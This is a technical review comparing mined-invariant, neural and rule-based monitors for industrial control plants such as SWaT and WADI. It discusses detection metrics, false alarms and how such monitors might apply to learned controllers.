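To test a monitor, researchers usually attack a plant that is running normally and compare the monitor's alarms with the times of the attacks. In one attack on SWaT, they raised the tank-level reading LIT101 by one millimetre every second. A PLC receiving these readings shuts the inlet valve too early, so the real tank can run dry. Wolsing and colleagues show that GeCo's level equation exposed this attack because the reported level rose faster than the measured flows could explain. Results across whole sets of attacks are more mixed and depend heavily on how researchers count detections.

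### The 2019 results

Feng and colleagues mined and tuned their rules on normal data, then applied them to the days with attacks. The WADI data had 15 types of attack over two days, and the SWaT data had 36 over four days. The WADI attackers played insiders who knew the process and had access to its communications. They could keep some relations intact, such as the balance between water in and water out, while pushing the plant into an abnormal state.

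Feng and colleagues compared the mined rules with the available design-derived rules, 22 for WADI and 38 for SWaT. They also trained a neural network that predicted the next sensor readings from the previous 60 seconds and raised an alarm when the actual readings differed too much from the predictions. They tuned its alarm threshold to the same two error limits as the mined rules, 0.0001 (strict) and 0.001 (loose).

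| Log | Monitor | True positive rate | False positive rate | Normal seconds flagged per day | Attack types detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI | 22 design-derived rules | 0.46 | 0.0060 | 518 | 14 of 15 |
| WADI | Neural network, strict | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 26 | 2 of 15 |
| WADI | Neural network, loose | 0.43 | 0.0012 | 104 | 8 of 15 |
| WADI | 3,259 mined rules | 0.41 | 0.0002 | 17 | 14 of 15 |
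| WADI | 45,847 mined rules | 0.47 | 0.0021 | 181 | 15 of 15 |
| SWaT | 38 design-derived rules | 0.76 | 0.0051 | 441 | 18 of 36 |
| SWaT | Neural network, strict | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 35 | 6 of 36 |
| SWaT | Neural network, loose | 0.62 | 0.0057 | 492 | 11 of 36 |
| SWaT | 5,805 mined rules | 0.71 | 0.0003 | 26 | 19 of 36 |
| SWaT | 17,737 mined rules | 0.79 | 0.0012 | 104 | 33 of 36 |

The smaller sets of mined rules improved on the engineers' rules mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On SWaT, the 5,805 mined rules flagged slightly fewer attack rows than the 38 design-derived rules, but they falsely flagged only 26 seconds of normal operation a day, compared with 441 for the design-derived rules. The mined rules' false positive rates on the attack days were still between 1.2 and 3 times the limits that Feng and colleagues had set during tuning. Lingering effects of the attacks may explain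 some of the excess.

Mined rules also covered parts of the plant that the engineers' rules did not. No design-derived rule for WADI could detect attacks on the pumps 1_P_005 and 1_P_006, which were meant to burst pipes. One mined rule, that 1_P_004 and 1_P_006 are off whenever 1_P_002 is off, flagged 95 per cent of those attack rows and no normal rows. But if these are standby pumps, like P102 in SWaT, the rule may have held only because the log contained no switch to a standby pump, and a legitimate switch would violate it.

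Feng and colleagues use a lenient standard for detection. They count an attack type as detected if the monitor flags a larger fraction of its rows than of normal rows. With a false positive rate of 0.0012, one flagged second is enough for a ten-minute attack. They also tried requiring five times the false positive rate, or four seconds out of 600. By that standard, the larger mined set still detected 31 of the 36 attack types on SWaT, but the number detected by the design-derived rules fell to 15. Averaged over attack types, the larger mined set flagged 49 per cent of an attack's rows and the design-derived rules flagged 30 per cent.

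Feng and colleagues attribute the neural network's poor performance to its use of residuals. Sensor noise blurs the boundary between normal and abnormal residuals, and an attacker who changes a reading slightly at each step can stay under the threshold. But their network judged each second separately and combined all the sensors into one distance. GeCo also uses residuals, but it adds them up over time for each signal, and it did better than the mined rules.

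### The 2025 re-run

Tests by outsiders on several plants are valuable because most researchers test their own method on very little data. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and found that they used 1.3 datasets on average. Wolsing and colleagues ran GeCo and five older detectors on four datasets. The five included SIMPLE, an earlier detector by some of the same researchers that combines four simple heuristics, and the rule miner of Feng and colleagues. The version of the rule miner they tested was re-implemented by a student in a practical project course, according to Wolsing (2026) in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*.

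| Log | Rule miner: attacks caught | Rule miner: false alarms | GeCo: attacks caught | GeCo: false alarms | SIMPLE: attacks caught | SIMPLE: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 86.1% | 182 | 86.1% | 4 | 75.0% | 18 |
| WADI | 42.9% | 2 | 78.6% | 0 | 64.3% | 8 |
| HAI | 50.0% | 12 | 90.0% | 8 | 88.0% | 4 |
| BATADAL | 100% | 865 | 100% | 0 | 71.4% | 4 |

The 2019 results counted flagged seconds, but Wolsing and colleagues count each unbroken stretch of alarm as one false alarm, however long it lasts, and ignore it if it lies within 60 seconds of an attack. By this count, 104 flagged seconds far from any attack could be anywhere from one false alarm to 104. The 182 false alarms on SWaT must mostly have been very short, because 97 per cent of the rows that the rule miner flagged were inside attacks. They would still interrupt an operator roughly 40 times a day.

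BATADAL produced 865 alarms over about 6,260 hours, or three or four a day. The bigger concern is that only 27 per cent of the flagged hours belonged to attacks. Some of the rule miner's conditions assume that each change in a sensor reading comes from a single control state. This probably holds much less well in BATADAL's hourly data, because a pump can switch on and off between two readings.

When Wolsing and colleagues re-ran the rule miner on WADI, it caught 6 of 14 attacks (42.9 per cent), whereas Feng and colleagues had reported 15 of 15. The two teams count detections differently. Feng and colleagues compare the flagged fraction of each attack type with the false positive rate, while Wolsing and colleagues give the share of individual attacks detected and state no minimum overlap. This can't explain the whole gap, because the fraction of attack rows flagged, which both teams calculate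 the same way, also fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The re-implementation, its settings or the version of the data must also have made a difference. On SWaT the results were closer, with 86.1 per cent of attacks detected in the re-run and 91.7 per cent in the original.

GeCo's results are much better, but Wolsing and colleagues chose its settings separately for each dataset. The safety margin S in the alarm threshold was 1.42 on SWaT, close to the recommended starting value, but 8.02 on HAI. An operator could raise S until the false alarms on normal data stopped, but couldn't tell how many detections were lost as a result without recorded attacks. Wolsing and colleagues also tested GeCo on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with S and the cap parameter G left at 1. GeCo detected all five attacks without a false alarm, though the test covered only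 6.7 hours.

On HAI, SIMPLE caught almost as many attacks as GeCo and raised half as many false alarms. A high detection rate on HAI is therefore weak evidence that equations between signals are necessary.

### Rules written by experts

Wolsing and colleagues also compared GeCo with rules that engineers had written for SWaT. They collected 63 rules from six publications and a list by the dataset's creators, then dropped 16 that raised many false alarms and 14 duplicates. The remaining 33 rules caught 19 of the 36 attacks (52.8 per cent) with three false alarms, while GeCo caught 31 attacks with four false alarms.

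Dropping rules after seeing their false alerts makes the remaining rules look better than they are. If the alerts came from the same log that produced the final score, the count of three false alarms is partly a result of the selection, and other rules among the 33 might prove bad on a new log. Wolsing and colleagues do not say which data they used to decide which rules to drop. Removing rules that fail on a separate stretch of normal data would be fair, and Feng and colleagues tuned their miner this way.

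A quarter of the collected rules were discarded as unusable on the plant for which experts had written them. This matches the 2019 results, in which the 38 design-derived rules flagged more than seven minutes of normal operation every day. Design documents describe ideal set points, but real sensor readings are noisy around them.

Using the design more systematically may avoid some of these errors. In *Deriving invariant checkers for critical infrastructure using axiomatic design principles*, Yoong, Palleti and colleagues (2021) start with what the plant must do and break each requirement down to the level of individual devices. For example, SWaT must move raw water from stage one to the feed tank in stage three. Pump P101 does this, and its proper state depends on the levels in both tanks (LIT101 and LIT301) and on valve MV201. These four signals form a group that should have an invariant.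 An algorithm then learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, to check each group.

Yoong and colleagues report that their checkers detected 13 attacks on SWaT and WADI without any false positives. Because the design supplies the groups, the checkers are less likely to leave out rare but legitimate parts of the plant's operation than if they relied on a log alone. But 13 attacks is a small test, and the result isn't comparable with the percentage detected of the 36 attacks in the SWaT dataset.

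### One long attack

Most papers on these datasets summarise a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of flagged rows that belong to attacks) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

On SWaT this score mainly reflects a single attack, number 28, on pump P302. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, point out that this attack is easy to detect because its effects spread through the whole plant. They give its share of all attack rows as more than 40 per cent in one passage and about 60 per cent in another.

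Their own results support the higher figure. One of the neural networks they tested had an F1 score of 0.72 but caught only five attacks. Even with perfect precision, that score requires a recall of 0.72 / (2 − 0.72), or 0.56, so the five attacks must contain at least 56 per cent of the attack rows. If attack 28 had only 40 per cent, the other four would need 16 per cent between them. But the other 40 of the dataset's 41 attacks would then average 1.5 per cent each, so four typical ones would supply only 6 per cent.

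The F1 score hardly distinguishes here between catching one attack and catching 15. Because attack 28 has a 60 per cent share, a monitor that flagged it perfectly and missed all the others would have a recall of 0.6, a precision of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75. The best model that Koistinen and colleagues tested caught 15 attacks and scored 0.77.

A useful monitor can also have a low F1 score when each row of data is scored separately. When Koistinen and colleagues changed the alarm rule of their best model to react only to sudden increases in its anomaly score, it caught 20 attacks instead of 15 and its false positive rate fell from 0.004 to 0.001, but its F1 score dropped to 0.03. The new rule tends to raise an alarm when an attack begins and then stop, so most of the attack rows count as misses, although one alarm may be all an operator needs.

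The long attack also explains why the smaller set of mined rules in the 2019 test flagged 71 per cent of all attack rows on SWaT but an average of only 30 per cent of the rows in each attack. Wolsing and colleagues report a time-aware version of F1 that stops long attacks from dominating the score. On SWaT, GeCo scores 86 on ordinary F1 and 70 on the time-aware version, while the rule miner scores 81 and 39. The gap between them is therefore 5 points on the ordinary score and 31 on the time-aware one.

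### How many false alarms are too many?

Koistinen and colleagues cite an industry view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many. Their alarm rule allows for about one every three hours. GeCo raised four false alarms on SWaT in about five days, far fewer than the rule miner, but that rate is still well over a hundred times one every six months.

The public datasets are too short to show that any monitor meets such a limit. By the same 3/n arithmetic, a monitor that raises no false alarms in two days, as GeCo did on WADI, could still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5 a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in six months, engineers would need to run the monitor for 18 months without a false alarm. GeCo also raised no false alarms in almost nine months of BATADAL data, but those data come from a simulated network and include attacks.

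A false alarm does less harm when someone can dismiss it quickly. Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alarms for the SWaT tank to six engineers from different industries. Each engineer analysed three real attacks and one false alarm. They misread only one of the 18 attack cases. Three recognised the false alarm, and two others said they could find no attack. One of them remarked that people who run such a plant would probably know whether a behaviour was expected. The group was small and recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but the results suggest that an alarm tied to one equation about one sensor is fairly easy to check.

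Setting a threshold on normal data doesn't guarantee the chosen false positive rate either. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combined each detector's residuals into one number and set a threshold that 99 per cent of the normal training data stayed below. That threshold should have flagged about 1 per cent of the normal rows in the SWaT test log. It flagged 1.3 per cent for GeCo but between 78.3 and 80.3 per cent for four neural-network detectors, which would make those four useless without recalibration.

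This supports the use of simple equations on SWaT, but GeCo did less well on WADI. Shi and colleagues found that a randomly chosen attack row had a larger combined residual than a randomly chosen normal row 89 per cent of the time on SWaT but only 68 per cent on WADI, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GeCo's alarms don't rely on the combined residual, so they can still catch attacks that it misses.

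### From a simulator to a real plant

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, asked whether detection results from a simulator carry over to a real facility whose data was not recorded for a security study. He ran 11 detectors on recordings from the Tennessee Eastman simulator (53 signals) and a real loop of pipes carrying liquid sodium (143 signals). He added the same kinds of disturbance to both sets of recordings, such as a drifting sensor or small set-point changes that look like an operator's work, and scaled each disturbance to the normal range of the signal it affected.

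Blakely fixed the false positive rate at 0.1 per cent before looking at any results. The detectors make a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so this rate allows about three false alarms a day. The detectors in his study most similar to mined invariants are the two "dependency" detectors, which learn how signals depend on each other. The "classical" group contains four older statistical methods. The table gives the best true positive rate in each group for disturbances too mild to trigger a simple limit alarm.

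| Disturbance | Dependency, simulator | Dependency, sodium loop | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 0.84 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Imitation of an operator | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unstable control loop | 0.95 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coupled signals moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
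| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drifting sensor | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dependency detectors did well on five of the seven disturbances in the simulator but on only one in the sodium loop. The oscillating flow was the only disturbance that the classical methods handled well in the simulator but not in the loop. None of the detectors in the table caught the replay of old readings. That should worry users of mined invariants too, because a full copy of an earlier normal period would satisfy every relation that held then.

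This does not clearly show that mined relations perform worse. Blakely tested neither GeCo nor the rule miner, and one of the classical methods, principal component analysis, also checks mined relations in a loose sense. It learns which linear combinations of readings normally stay almost constant and flags rows that depart from them.

The ranking of the detectors carried over better than their detection rates. At the 0.1 per cent budget, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation), so about 22 per cent of detector pairs swapped order. The correlation stayed positive at every budget, but its statistical significance depended on how the results were pooled, and Blakely claims only a positive association. An engineer might use a simulator to choose between two detectors, but should not expect the same detection rates in a real plant.

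The comparison can't show whether the simulation was responsible, since the two processes also differ in size and chemistry. The sodium loop was also an easy case in one respect, because its record contained no startups, shutdowns or episodes of trouble, and 96 per cent of its segments were steady operation. Blakely expects more flexible models to do better in a plant that often changes its operating mode.

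### Staged trouble and unchanging controllers

Researchers staged the trouble in all of these tests. They attacked SWaT, WADI and HAI themselves and simulated the attacks in BATADAL. Blakely added disturbances to old recordings, so the controller could not react to them, and if he altered a valve command, the downstream readings did not change in response. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well mined invariants detect faults such as pump wear or blocked filters, which develop more slowly and without an attacker's intent.

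Each plant also ran the same control program during the attacks as in the normal log from which the invariants were mined. The false alarms came from noise, unusual conditions or the after-effects of attacks, not from a change in how the plant was controlled.

The attacks mostly falsified readings, altered set points or overrode pumps and valves. When a learned controller makes a bad decision, the set points are unaltered, the sensors still report the true state of the water, and the pumps and valves still follow the controller's commands. None of these logs contains such a case, so GeCo's 86 per cent on SWaT does not estimate how often it would flag one.

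## Which mined relations say anything about the controller?

GeCo's tank equation and the rule that valve MV101 is open when the level is low can both hold throughout a log, but only the rule depends on the controller. A miner outputs both kinds of relation without distinguishing them. Feng and colleagues do not sort their rules by what makes them true, and Wolsing and colleagues fit the same equation templates to sensors and actuators. The division into physical, control-logic and regime-bound relations is therefore this report's interpretation of what these miners produce, not an established classification.

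### Three kinds of relation

A physical relation holds whichever controller is running. The coefficients of the tank equation are some evidence that it is a physical relation. Inflow and outflow pass through the same tank, so both coefficients should reflect the same area. The inflow coefficient of 0.192 implies an area of 1.45 square metres and the outflow coefficient of 0.197 implies 1.41, a difference of less than 3 per cent. A match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence in the log.

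A control-logic relation holds because the present controller enforces it. The mined WADI rule with the cut point of 59.04 is an example:

1_LT_001 < 59.04 ⇒ 1_MV_004 = OFF

The sensor 1_LT_001 measures the level in a raw-water tank, and 1_MV_004 is a motorised valve in the same stage. The valve stays shut at a level of 50 because of how the plant's controller works, although it could physically open at that level.

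A regime-bound relation holds in the log only because the log covers a limited range of conditions. In WADI, the main condition is demand, because preset demand settings for six consumer tanks drive the whole testbed. As an invented example, suppose the settings always had consumer tank 1 filling whenever tank 2 was filling. A miner could then output the rule that the valve to tank 1 is open whenever the valve to tank 2 is open. The rule would fail the first time tank 2 needed water and tank 1 didn't. Feng and colleagues do not name a rule that broke under new demand, but they warn that a log covering only part of a plant's operation can lead to a high false positive rate.

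Mined relations often depend on both the controller and the particular log they were mined from. In *SRLR*, Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025) noted that the SWaT level meter LIT301 stayed between 780 and 1,020 millimetres in the training log, and made a rule that flags any reading outside that range. The range probably depends partly on the control program, which keeps the level within a band, and partly on how far the level happened to overshoot that band while the log was recorded.

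Feng and colleagues' miner also produces mixed rules by design, because it keeps "low ⇒ open and flow" in place of the redundant "low ⇒ open". The longer rule joins a decision by the controller (the valve opens) to a physical consequence (water flows). When the rule fails, an operator has to check the readings to find out whether the controller left the valve shut or the pipe was blocked.

### What each kind detects

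The table shows how a monitor would respond to four events if it used only one kind of relation. The entries follow from the definitions, and nobody has measured them on a learned controller.

| Event | Physical relation | Control-logic relation | Regime-bound relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker falsifies a sensor reading | Alarm, unless the attacker makes the other readings match | Often no alarm, because the controller obeys the false reading | Alarm only if the reading breaks a pattern in the log |
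| The controller takes a harmful action | No alarm | Alarm if the old controller would have acted differently | Alarm if the plant enters conditions that the log lacks |
| A harmless new policy takes over | No alarm | False alarm wherever it differs from the old one | False alarm if it creates new conditions |
| Demand follows a new pattern | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

Control-logic relations can miss a falsified sensor. Suppose an attacker makes LIT101 read 450 millimetres when the tank is nearly full. The PLC opens the valve, as its program requires, so the rule "low ⇒ open" still holds while the tank overflows. The tank equation fails immediately, because no flow could cause such a sudden drop in the reading.

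Zhou and colleagues provide some measured support for this entry. They recovered formulas for SWaT's actuators and found that the formulas could not detect attacks on sensors with no fixed relation to an actuator. They put 11 of the dataset's 36 attacks in this group. One of these falsified LIT301, and they added the range rule to catch it.

The two cases that matter most for a learned controller are a harmful action and a harmless new policy. Unlike physical relations, control-logic relations can raise an alarm in either case. Such an alarm shows that the controller acted differently from the one running when the log was made, but not whether the difference is harmful.

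### An overflow with no residual

The tank equation shows how large this gap is. Suppose a learned policy controls MV101 and leaves it open when the level reaches 800 millimetres. The inflow is 2.5 cubic metres per hour, the outflow is zero and the rim of the tank is at 1,000 millimetres (an invented figure). The equation predicts that in each second the level will rise by:

0.192 × 2.5 + 0.009 = 0.489 millimetres

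The water therefore reaches the rim after 200 / 0.489, or about 410 seconds. Until then, the level rises as the equation predicts, so the residual is zero apart from noise and GeCo's running total never approaches its threshold.

The equation eventually fails when water spills over the rim, because the level stops rising while FIT101 still shows an inflow. The residual then jumps to 0.489. With the illustrative settings used earlier (a drift of 0.2 and a threshold of 6), the alarm comes 21 seconds after the overflow begins. It correctly indicates that water is leaving the tank by an unmetered route, but too late to prevent the spill.

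A control-logic rule would do much better. If the old PLC always closed the valve at 800 millimetres, a miner could have found the rule that MV101 is closed whenever the level is above 800. That rule is violated almost immediately, leaving nearly seven minutes to shut the valve.

But control-logic rules also react to the harmless change described earlier, where a new policy lets the tank run lower before refilling it. If the policy refills at 400 millimetres instead of 500 and the pump runs at 2.5 cubic metres per hour, the rule "low ⇒ open" fails for about 207 seconds before each refill. With four refills a day, the monitor would produce almost 14 minutes of false alarms each day, about twice as long as the alarm before the overflow. An operator who switched off the control-logic rules in response would also lose the overflow warning.

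Control-logic rules also cover only part of what the PLC does. Between 500 and 800 millimetres, the valve may be open or shut, depending on whether the tank is filling or draining. A rule that checks one log row at a time can't capture this. A policy that opened and shut the valve twenty times an hour around 650 millimetres could wear it out without breaking the rules or the tank equation.

GeCo's equations for actuators probably don't fill this gap. A valve that switches a few times a day is nearly always where it was one second earlier, so an equation that predicts no change is right almost all the time. The equation produces a residual when the valve moves, but not when the valve fails to move.

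A fixed limit chosen by an engineer avoids both problems. An alarm at 900 millimetres would sound about 205 seconds before the overflow and would never react to a policy that refills at 400 millimetres. Unlike a mined relation, the limit is based on what the plant's owner wants to avoid, whichever controller is running.

The tank equation could make such a limit more useful by predicting when the water will reach it. With these flows, an alarm set to sound when the predicted time drops below five minutes would go off at about 853 millimetres, earlier than the one at 900. But the prediction assumes that the flows stay the same, so a policy that always closes the valve at 870 would trigger a needless alarm every time.

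### Why a log mixes the plant with its controller

A mined relation can look physical while depending on the controller, so engineers who keep only the relations that look physical may still get false alarms from new policies.

Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone mined invariants. In system identification, they fit a model of a plant to recorded inputs and outputs, and they often have to use data recorded under feedback control. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), the main reason is probably that the data come from normal operation with the controller switched on, for example in water supply and treatment.

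A plant with one input and one output is enough to show the difficulty. Let y be the deviation of a tank's level from its target and u the controller's command, where a positive command adds water. Suppose that:

y(t+1) = a · y(t) + b · u(t) + noise

The number a is the fraction of a deviation that would remain after one step if the controller did nothing, and b is the effect of one unit of command. The controller is proportional, so it responds to a deviation with a command k times as large in the opposite direction:

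u(t) = −k · y(t)

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

y(t+1) = (a − bk) · y(t) + noise

The log reveals the value of a − bk, but not a and b separately. Two quite different plants can produce the same log:

| Plant | a | b | a − bk when k = 2 | a − bk when k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If left alone, plant A keeps its level and plant B returns towards its target. Plant B reacts half as strongly to commands as plant A. Under a controller with k = 2, both reduce a deviation to 60 per cent of its size in one step.

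Suppose the real plant is A but the miner has picked B, which fits the log equally well. The monitor works until someone replaces the controller with one that has k = 3. If the level is 10 millimetres too high, the new controller gives a command of −30. The real deviation falls to 4 millimetres on average, while the mined equation predicts 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 5. The residual is one millimetre, and a monitor that sums such residuals could raise an alarm even though the plant has not changed. The mined coefficients were right only for the old controller, although the equation looks like a physical law because it contains only a level and a command.

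Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) gave the general form of this example in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*. For any number γ, a plant with the coefficients a + γk and b + γ fits the data exactly as well as the real one. Plant B is the case γ = −0.1. A longer log doesn't help, because all these plants still fit it equally well. They point out that knowing k doesn't help either. An engineer who knows a can find b, though. For example, if a tank without any flow keeps its level, then a must be 1, so b = (1 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.2.

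They also describe a worse failure. Some methods look for correlations between input and output without specifying which causes which. When the only disturbances are in the plant's output, such a method can return the inverse of the controller's rule as its model of the plant. Rule miners also compare conditions within a row without specifying a direction of cause, which helps explain why so much of their output describes the controller.

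### How to separate them

In the example, the two plants look the same because the command is always −2 times the deviation. Anything that disturbs this ratio helps to tell them apart. Suppose the level is 10 millimetres too high and someone adds 5 to the controller's command of −20. Plant A's next deviation is 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 millimetres on average, and plant B's is 8 − 0.1 × 15 = 6.5. An operator who changes the set point has the same effect, because the command then depends on the new target as well as the level.

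A second controller also works. If the log covers a period with k = 2 and another with k = 3, it gives two equations for the real plant:

a − 2b = 0.6

a − 3b = 0.4

The only solution is a = 1.0 and b = 0.2. Gustavsson and colleagues proved a general version for linear plants. If every input receives its own independent and sufficiently varied test signal, the data determine the plant regardless of the feedback. Without any test signals, the log must contain at least 1 + (number of inputs / number of outputs) different controllers. For a plant with as many inputs as outputs, two suitably different controllers are enough. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) later brought the common methods into one framework for linear plants with several inputs and outputs, under feedback that is generally linear and unchanging.

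This result implies that when a plant moves from a PLC to a learned controller, the change of policy that breaks the control-logic rules also makes the physical relations easier to find. Engineers who mine a log covering both controllers should get more reliable equations than from a log of either one alone, provided that the two policies really differ and the plant stays the same. The theorem covers linear plants, and nobody appears to have tried this with a miner such as GeCo.

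Plant owners may worry that test signals would disturb production. Gustavsson and colleagues found that good experiments don't require switching off the feedback. For a simple plant with a limit on how much the output may vary, they showed that the most accurate estimates come from controlling the plant as tightly as possible and then adding random variation to the command until the output's variation reaches the limit. Switching between two controllers can give equally accurate estimates. An experiment without feedback can't match that accuracy except in a special case.

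It is harder to check afterwards whether the separation has worked. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the data alone can't in general confirm that a fitted model describes the real plant, because a more complicated plant could have produced the same log. So an engineer has to know roughly how complicated the plant is before trusting the result.

The risk is low for the SWaT tank equation. It uses measured flows instead of commands, and the pump responds partly to the level of another tank, so the outflow isn't a fixed multiple of the level in this one. The PLC also switches its valve fully on or off instead of using proportional control. The risk is greater in a plant where a controller adjusts a valve smoothly and keeps conditions close to a set point for weeks, as in many heating and chemical processes.

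A learned controller's log may be less ambiguous than the one in the example. A neural network is usually non-linear, so its commands are unlikely to be an exact multiple of one reading, and any random actions it still tries act as test signals. But a smooth network that stays near one operating point behaves almost like a proportional controller, so its log may be nearly as ambiguous.

### Invariants that include the controller

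Some researchers have made use of the mixture instead of trying to separate it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, mined what they called control invariants for drones and ground rovers. These are equations that predict how a vehicle responds to its targets:

x(t+1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t)

y(t) = C · x(t) + D · u(t)

For a drone's roll (its sideways tilt), u is the target angle, y is the predicted angle and x is a set of three numbers that summarise the recent motion. The equations relate the target directly to the movement, without including the motor commands. The matrices A, B, C and D therefore combine the effects of the vehicle's weight and shape with those of its control program's settings, just as a − bk combines plant and controller.

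The form of the equations comes from textbook physics for each type of vehicle and from a standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which calculates its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Real control programs are more complicated, but Choi and colleagues found the approximation good enough to catch attacks. They flew or drove each vehicle on 20 missions and fitted the matrices to the recordings. For one real drone, the fit stopped improving after about five missions.

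The monitor runs inside the vehicle's control program. It calculates the expected motion from the targets alone for a short window, 2.6 seconds on that drone, and compares the average squared error with a threshold. After each window it restarts from the vehicle's actual state, so small approximation errors don't build up.

Choi and colleagues tested the monitor on 11 combinations of vehicle and control program, some of them simulated. It raised no alarms during 20 new normal missions per vehicle. They then simulated attacks during another 20 missions per vehicle, and the monitor detected every attack, on average 0.2 seconds after it began.

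Two of their results concern the controller directly. In one, the monitor detected a type of attack that changed the controller's settings in flight, such as the strength of its response to an error. In the other, they fitted equations to a drone running the control program PX4 and used them to predict the same drone's behavior under another program, ArduCopter. The predictions were clearly wrong even though neither program was faulty, which shows that a mined relation can fail just because the controller changed. Engineers wrote both programs, but a change from one learned policy to another should have the same effect if it alters the vehicle's response enough.

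The monitor can't detect whether a target is sensible. If the navigation software directs a drone into a wall and the drone follows precisely, the equations hold until the impact. Choi and colleagues exclude attacks on such higher-level components, including computer vision. At Meta's data centres, a control invariant would therefore check the conventional equipment that carries out the learned policy's airflow targets, but not the targets themselves.

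### Recovering the controller's formula

Zhou and colleagues model only the controller. Their method, SRLR, uses logged sensor readings and commands to find a formula that predicts the controller's commands. They designed it for security companies that can record a PLC's inputs and outputs but aren't allowed to read its code. The monitor feeds live readings into the formula and raises an alarm when the controller's commands differ too much from the formula's output.

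SRLR uses symbolic regression, which searches for a formula instead of fitting the coefficients of a given one. A neural network writes candidate formulas symbol by symbol, such as a plus sign, a reading or a constant. SRLR scores each candidate on how well it reproduces the logged commands, with a penalty for length, and the network learns by trial and error to write better ones. The method can split the log into periods by controller mode, and it drops the rows that fit worst in case they are outliers. For controllers that use sums over time or rates of change, it searches in the frequency domain, where these become multiplications and divisions.

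SRLR worked very well on a simulated controller that regulates the frequency of a power grid and switches to a different formula when the error passes 0.1. It recovered both formulas approximately and put the switching point at 0.0979. It detected three types of attack with F1 scores between 0.98 and 1.00. The attacks injected false commands, altered the controller's settings or disabled it for short periods.

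On SWaT, SRLR produced 15 rules that held throughout the training log. On the attack days, the F1 score was 0.833, with 98 per cent precision and 72 per cent recall. These figures are optimistic because Zhou and colleagues tried every possible alarm threshold on the test data and reported the best result, which an operator without recorded attacks could not do. They also report a false positive rate of 0.0068, or almost ten minutes of false alarms a day. The precision and recall imply a lower rate of about 0.002, so the two sets of figures may come from different settings.

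The recovered formulas are also less like the real program than the term "logic recovery" suggests. For pump P205 in SWaT's second stage, SRLR found that the pump is on when this expression is zero or more:

AIT202³ · FIT201 − AIT203 · FIT201(earlier) + AIT203 − 2 · AIT203(earlier)

AIT202 and AIT203 are readings from water-quality analysers, and FIT201 is the flow. An engineer is unlikely to have programmed a pump to respond to the cube of a water-quality reading. The real rule is probably simpler, and this expression happened to have the right sign throughout the log. If so, the relation is regime-bound even though it looks like control logic, and it could fail when the water quality changes, even if the PLC's code stays the same.

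### Would either method work for a neural policy?

Neither team tested a neural policy, so the answer has to be inferred from how the methods work. The control invariants of Choi and colleagues assume a nearly linear response. A neural policy that keeps a drone level might well satisfy this assumption for gentle movements, and the monitor doesn't need access to the network's internals. The approximation would be worse in sharp turns. Even with ordinary control programs, the largest prediction errors came at the peaks of a movement. Wider thresholds would avoid false alarms but miss smaller departures.

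Zhou and colleagues say that SRLR can't handle model predictive control, because a short formula can't easily represent the solution of an optimisation problem. A network trained to imitate such an optimiser, like the one on the Mini Wheelbot, reproduces the same decisions and should be just as hard to summarise. A policy that works a single valve could be easier, since training might lead it to something close to a simple switching point. If the policy has no such simple form, the penalty on length would push SRLR towards a formula that only roughly matches it, and the mismatch would appear as a constant background of errors.

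The owner of a learned controller can usually access the policy itself, while Zhou and colleagues' security companies cannot. Engineers could feed the network any combination of readings, including ones that never occurred in the log, and record its commands. This would give SRLR far more varied data and make regime-bound formulas less likely. Engineers could also skip the formula and run a second copy of the network as the monitor. If the copy received the same readings and used the same random choices, any difference between its commands and the logged ones would point to tampering, a hardware fault or an unannounced update.

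A copy can't reveal a bad decision, though, because it makes the same one. In the overflow example, the copy would also leave MV101 open at 800 millimetres, and its command would match the policy's until the water reached the rim. A formula mined from the policy's own log has a similar weakness. If the policy regularly let the tank fill to 950 millimetres during logging, that level would count as normal under the formula.

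## How have learned controllers been monitored so far?

Nobody appears to have published a study that mines invariants from a plant's log and tests them on a learned controller. The closest studies each cover only part of that experiment.

*Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference* (Stein, Elbaum and colleagues, 2020) mined relations from recordings of a drone and a simulated semi-autonomous car. In one relation, the car's throttle is at zero with a probability above 0.99 when the car is in autonomous mode and a pedestrian is on the roadway. Unlike the rules that Feng and colleagues mined, this control-logic relation tolerates exceptions. But Stein and colleagues wanted to describe how such vehicles behave, not to catch a bad policy.

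*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) mines tank balances and links between actuators and flows from a water plant's records of normal operation. It uses these relations to protect a learned anomaly detector, which does not control anything. In *PIA* (2026), a language-model agent writes the relations for a water network and a fixed program checks them. This system also looks for problems in the plant rather than in a learned controller.

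The measured evidence on learned controllers therefore comes from other kinds of monitor, which researchers have tested mostly on simulated robots and simple games.

### Three ways to get into trouble

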